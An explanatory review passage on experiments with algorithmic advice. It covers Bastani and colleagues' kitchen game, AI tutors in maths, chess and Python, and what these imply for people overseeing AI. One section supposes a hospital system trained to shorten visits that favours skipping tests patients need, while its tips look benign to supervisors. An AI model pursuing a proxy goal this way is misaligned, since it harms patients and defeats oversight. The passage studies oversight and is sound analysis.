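The full kitchen provides little evidence either way, because players in every group increasingly acted in line with all of the tips. The share who never let the server cook rose at about the same rate with or without a tip. Most people could evidently find these rules on their own.

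The perfect scores are better evidence of learning. A player who gives the server two burgers to cook can still waste steps by starting them late, letting the sous-chef cook too early, or plating in the wrong order. Players who finished in 34 steps avoided all these mistakes, although the tip mentioned only the cooking. Some of their other moves may have followed from the tip, but probably not all.

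Comparing only rounds in which the server cooked twice could separate learning from side effects. If players with the tip got better at chopping and plating from one such round to the next, the tip alone could not explain it. But Bastani and colleagues report cross-compliance only for whole groups. They also never took the tip away, so the experiment does not show whether players would have kept the strategy without it. Players never moved to a different kitchen where they would have needed the reason behind the tip. They practised one game with no element of chance, most for under half an hour, and played in the understaffed kitchen only four times.

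## What the results mean for people who work with or oversee AI

Many players in the main trial did not follow the algorithm's tip. Bastani and colleagues ran a second preregistered experiment, again with the kitchen that loses its chef, to test whether getting more people to follow the tip would increase its benefit. They recruited 1,967 people, of whom 1,496 finished and passed the checks, and randomly assigned them to five groups.

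One group got only the tip "Server should cook twice". A second group was also paid to follow it. In the first two rounds without the chef, these players earned the maximum pay for a round if the server cooked two burgers. A third group got the tip with a message saying that it might seem counterintuitive but that most of the best players had used it to reach 34 steps. A fourth group got both the payment and the message. The last group saw the human tip, "Server should cook once", for one round and then the algorithm's tip, so that players could give up their old habit in two stages.

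The table compares three of these groups with the players who got only the tip, in the final round:

| Added to the tip | Change in compliance | Steps saved | Steps saved if the forecast held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | +18 points | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Payment and message | +13 points | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Message | +8 points | −0.2 | 0.16 |

Players who read only the message took slightly longer than players who got only the tip. Introducing the tip in two stages did not meaningfully raise compliance by the end of the game. Bastani and colleagues thought, based on players' comments, that the halfway step had confused people, which is plausible because the second tip contradicts the first. Although the one gradual method they tested did not work, they still recommend interfaces that help people adapt gradually.

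Bastani and colleagues conclude that more obedience does not necessarily bring better results, because people also have to learn how to fit a tip into the rest of their work. Their evidence for this is weaker than they suggest. The last column shows the expected gain if every additional player who obeyed had saved about 2 steps, roughly what the algorithm predicted for full adoption. The payment group's gain was close to the expected one. The other two groups gained less than expected, but the published test statistics imply a margin of error of 0.4 to 0.5 steps either way, so the experiment can't show whether the extra obedience saved no steps or as many as predicted.

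The payment may also have slowed learning. Once the server had cooked twice, players had no financial reason to finish the two rounds with this payment quickly, so they had less reason to work out the remaining moves. After the payments stopped, players who had complied tended to keep complying. It is less clear that the message had a similar lasting effect, because the accounts of when it appeared differ. According to the article, it appeared only in the first two rounds without the chef, but Bastani and colleagues write in the online appendix that players saw it in all four.

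Compliance is a poor measure of success for an employer. A company that only counted how many workers followed the advice would have judged all three tips successful, including the one after which players were slightly slower.

### What players thought of the advice

After the game, players wrote what they thought of their tip and how they used it. A person outside the research team sorted the comments into positive, neutral and negative. In the understaffed kitchen, the human tip drew far fewer negative comments than the algorithm tip, even though the human tip was wrong and the algorithm tip was right. It also drew slightly more positive comments, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Each player saw only one tip, so nobody compared the two directly.

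One player liked the human tip because they thought the server could cook one burger, but any more would take too many steps. The algorithm tip was meant to correct this belief. Several players who got the algorithm tip wrote that they ignored it at first and then found it helped. Another tried it in the second round and did worse, tried it again in the third with no more success, and ignored it in the last.

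Players in the main trial did not know who or what had chosen their tip. People at work often would know, and some people distrust advice because it comes from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Bastani and colleagues therefore ran a pilot in which one group saw the usual tip and another saw the same tip labeled "Tip from AI Algorithm". They found no significant difference in compliance or final scores, and compliance was slightly higher with the label.

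They take this as a sign that algorithm aversion is unlikely here, but only 90 of the 200 people they recruited completed the pilot. With about 45 players in each group, the pilot could miss even a 20-percentage-point difference in compliance. Players also read in the label that the algorithm had analyzed past strategies and picked the best tip for them. The pilot therefore tested the disclosure together with a recommendation, and people might react differently if told only that the advice comes from an AI.

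### Can people use tips to supervise an AI?

Bastani and colleagues draw lessons for designing interfaces between people and AI. They do not discuss supervising AI systems, so any lesson for supervisors is an inference from their results.

A supervisor can check a short tip before adopting it, which isn't possible with the numbers inside the neural network that led to the tip. Anyone who knows the kitchen can read "Server should cook twice", think through what would happen, and try it for a few rounds.

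But reading a tip is not enough if people judge it by how familiar it seems. When phase-one players voted on advice for the understaffed kitchen, the correct tip was not among the top three, so at most 17% chose it. A panel of these players would have rejected the best advice and approved a wrong rule. This is only one case, and in the full kitchen the players' favourite was at least consistent with the optimal policy. Still, people's approval is least reliable where their habits are wrong, which is also where a tip is most valuable.

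Testing the tip worked better than voting on it, but the game made testing unusually easy. Players saw their score within minutes, the score measured exactly what they were paid for, and luck played no part. Even so, some players gave up on a correct tip because their first attempts went badly. A hospital would need a controlled trial to judge a new rule for its doctors, and would have to give them time to get used to the rule before measuring its effects.

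A good tip is also weak evidence that the system behind it has the right goal. Suppose a hospital trains a system to keep patients' visits short. The system might well lead to the tip that doctors should order tests early, which is good for everyone. In other situations, it might favour skipping a test that a patient needs, because this shortens the visit too. A supervisor who saw only the tip would have no reason to worry. The kitchen algorithm would be especially bad at revealing such a problem, because it drops rules that apply in fewer than 10% of the recorded situations. A supervisor who wants to know how a system behaves in rare cases needs to examine the policy itself.

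People who oversee AI also need a reason to keep checking it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, in work without Osbert Bastani, argue that motivating people to check becomes harder as AI improves. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, modern systems fail rarely but unpredictably, and organizations may have to pay more to keep people watching for these failures.

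Bastani and colleagues suggest in their preprint replacing the optimal policy with one estimated from the records of the best human workers in driving, health care and other safety-critical work, where algorithms may be less reliable than people. Supervisors would then at least know that the advice came from proven practice. But such tips cannot go beyond what the best workers have found. In the understaffed kitchen, a policy copied from the top players would probably have had the server cook one burger, as the human tip did.

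### Help that builds skill and help that replaces it

Supervisors can catch a system's mistakes only if they know the work well enough to recognize them. Osbert Bastani later studied whether people still gain that knowledge when an AI helps them.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. Their paper, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, appeared in *PNAS* in 2025, and an earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the setup. In the fall of 2023, about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. A teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on their own, and then they took an exam without notes or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

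The classes differed only in the practice period. Some students had their textbook and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT that used OpenAI's GPT-4. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but also had the correct solutions, the teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints rather than answers.

During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than those with only the textbook, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, a drop of 5.4 points from an average of 32 out of 100. The 95% confidence interval for this loss runs from about 3% to about 30%. The GPT Tutor group did about as well as the textbook group, so the tutor's hints avoided the harm, but the large gains during practice did not carry over to the exam.

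The most common message students sent to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" When the researchers asked that question, GPT Base was right only 51% of the time. But its mistakes do not seem to explain the lower exam scores, because students did not do much worse on exam problems whose practice versions GPT Base often got wrong. Bastani and colleagues think students used the chatbot as a crutch and therefore practised less. If so, a more accurate chatbot would not solve the problem, and might make asking for answers more tempting.

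Students with GPT Base did not notice that they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they would have without it. People's own impressions are therefore a poor way to tell whether an AI is teaching them anything.

Stefanos Poulidis of the business school INSEAD, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani ran a chess experiment on who should decide when help arrives. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025) on how Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders*, reports that the participants were 216 chess club members who had trained for at least a year, about half of them 18 or younger. They practised at home for twelve weeks. Everyone got automatic tips at important moments in their games. One group could also ask for help at any time and have the program reveal the best move.

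Players who got only the automatic tips improved by 64%, compared with 30% for those who could also ask for help, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*. The gap remained in tests several weeks later. Players with the help button used it sparingly at first, but by the end they asked for the best move every three or four moves. In interviews, players said they knew this would hurt their learning. Strong players also overused the button, and people who played for enjoyment overused it only somewhat less.

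The players with the button reported being less engaged, although one might expect more control to make students more engaged, as Poulidis notes in INSEAD Knowledge. Both groups got automatic tips, so the comparison shows the harm of adding the button but not whether the tips helped. Knowledge at Wharton also recommends making students wait for a hint or limiting how many hints they can request. Those ideas are sensible, but the comparison did not test them.

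Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, independently reached a similar conclusion about unaided work. But in another experiment, students with unrestricted access to an AI tutor did better on a test than students who had to read on their own before they could use it.

In the most recent of these studies, *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues ran a Python programming course at ten high schools in Taipei from January to June 2025. All students had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which withheld answers until a student had made a serious effort. Half were assigned a fixed series of practice problems that went from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each new problem but gave no additional advice.

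The algorithm estimates how much a student knows, how fast the student learns, and how far the student could get with more practice. After each problem, a language model assesses the number of serious attempts and the quality of the student's conversation with the chatbot, and the algorithm uses both to update its estimates. It then simulates many sequences of future problems, finds the one that should lead to the best performance, and assigns a problem at the first difficulty level in that sequence.

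The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 students who took part. It excludes students who dropped out or were suspected of cheating, among others, and the researchers found no significant difference in dropout between the groups. On a written exam taken without devices, students with personalized problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.28. Chung and colleagues write that this could equal six to nine months of schooling, but they base that conversion on how much students typically learn in a year across other subjects and countries, so it is weak evidence about a Python course. The gain was 0.215 standard deviations for beginners and close to zero for students who already knew some Python.

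Students in the personalized group spent more time on problems and made more attempts, though they did not solve more of them. They also asked the chatbot more questions about how things work and made fewer requests for answers. Chung and colleagues think this extra engagement explains the better exam results, but acknowledge they cannot be sure because they randomized the order of the problems and not the students' effort.

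Together, these experiments suggest that it matters how much of the work an AI leaves to the person. A chess player who is shown the best move has nothing left to figure out in that position. A kitchen manager who reads "Server should cook twice" still has to decide when the server should start, who should chop and who should plate. In Taipei, the algorithm only chose a suitable problem and left the student to solve it. This may be better for learning, but it makes the AI harder to oversee, because a student who could disagree with a tip can't easily tell whether the algorithm has chosen the wrong problem.

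### Was the kitchen study the first of its kind?

In the preprint, Bastani and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, they are the first to show empirically that machine learning can improve human decision making. That claim was too broad, because in the article they cite a large body of evidence that machine predictions improve one-shot decisions. In the article, they claim only to be the first to show that tips based on reinforcement learning can improve sequential decisions.

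Even this claim depends on what counts as a tip. Falk Lieder's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen was also using reinforcement learning to discover good planning strategies and teach them to people. Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder turned such strategies into flowcharts in *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2021), and people who received the flowcharts made better decisions in three kinds of sequential problems. The kitchen article does not cite the group's work.

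A flowchart describes how to approach a whole task, and everyone gets the same one, whereas a kitchen tip corrects what players already do. Choosing advice to correct existing behavior is the more original part of Bastani and colleagues' work. Others also had the general idea that people can learn to make better sequential decisions from a reinforcement learning system.

In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Improve People's Planning Strategies*, Callaway and colleagues (2022), from Lieder's group, built an automated tutor that taught people which information to look up before choosing a route. The training also helped them with a harder task they had not practised, which the kitchen study did not test, and the benefits lasted after the tutoring ended.
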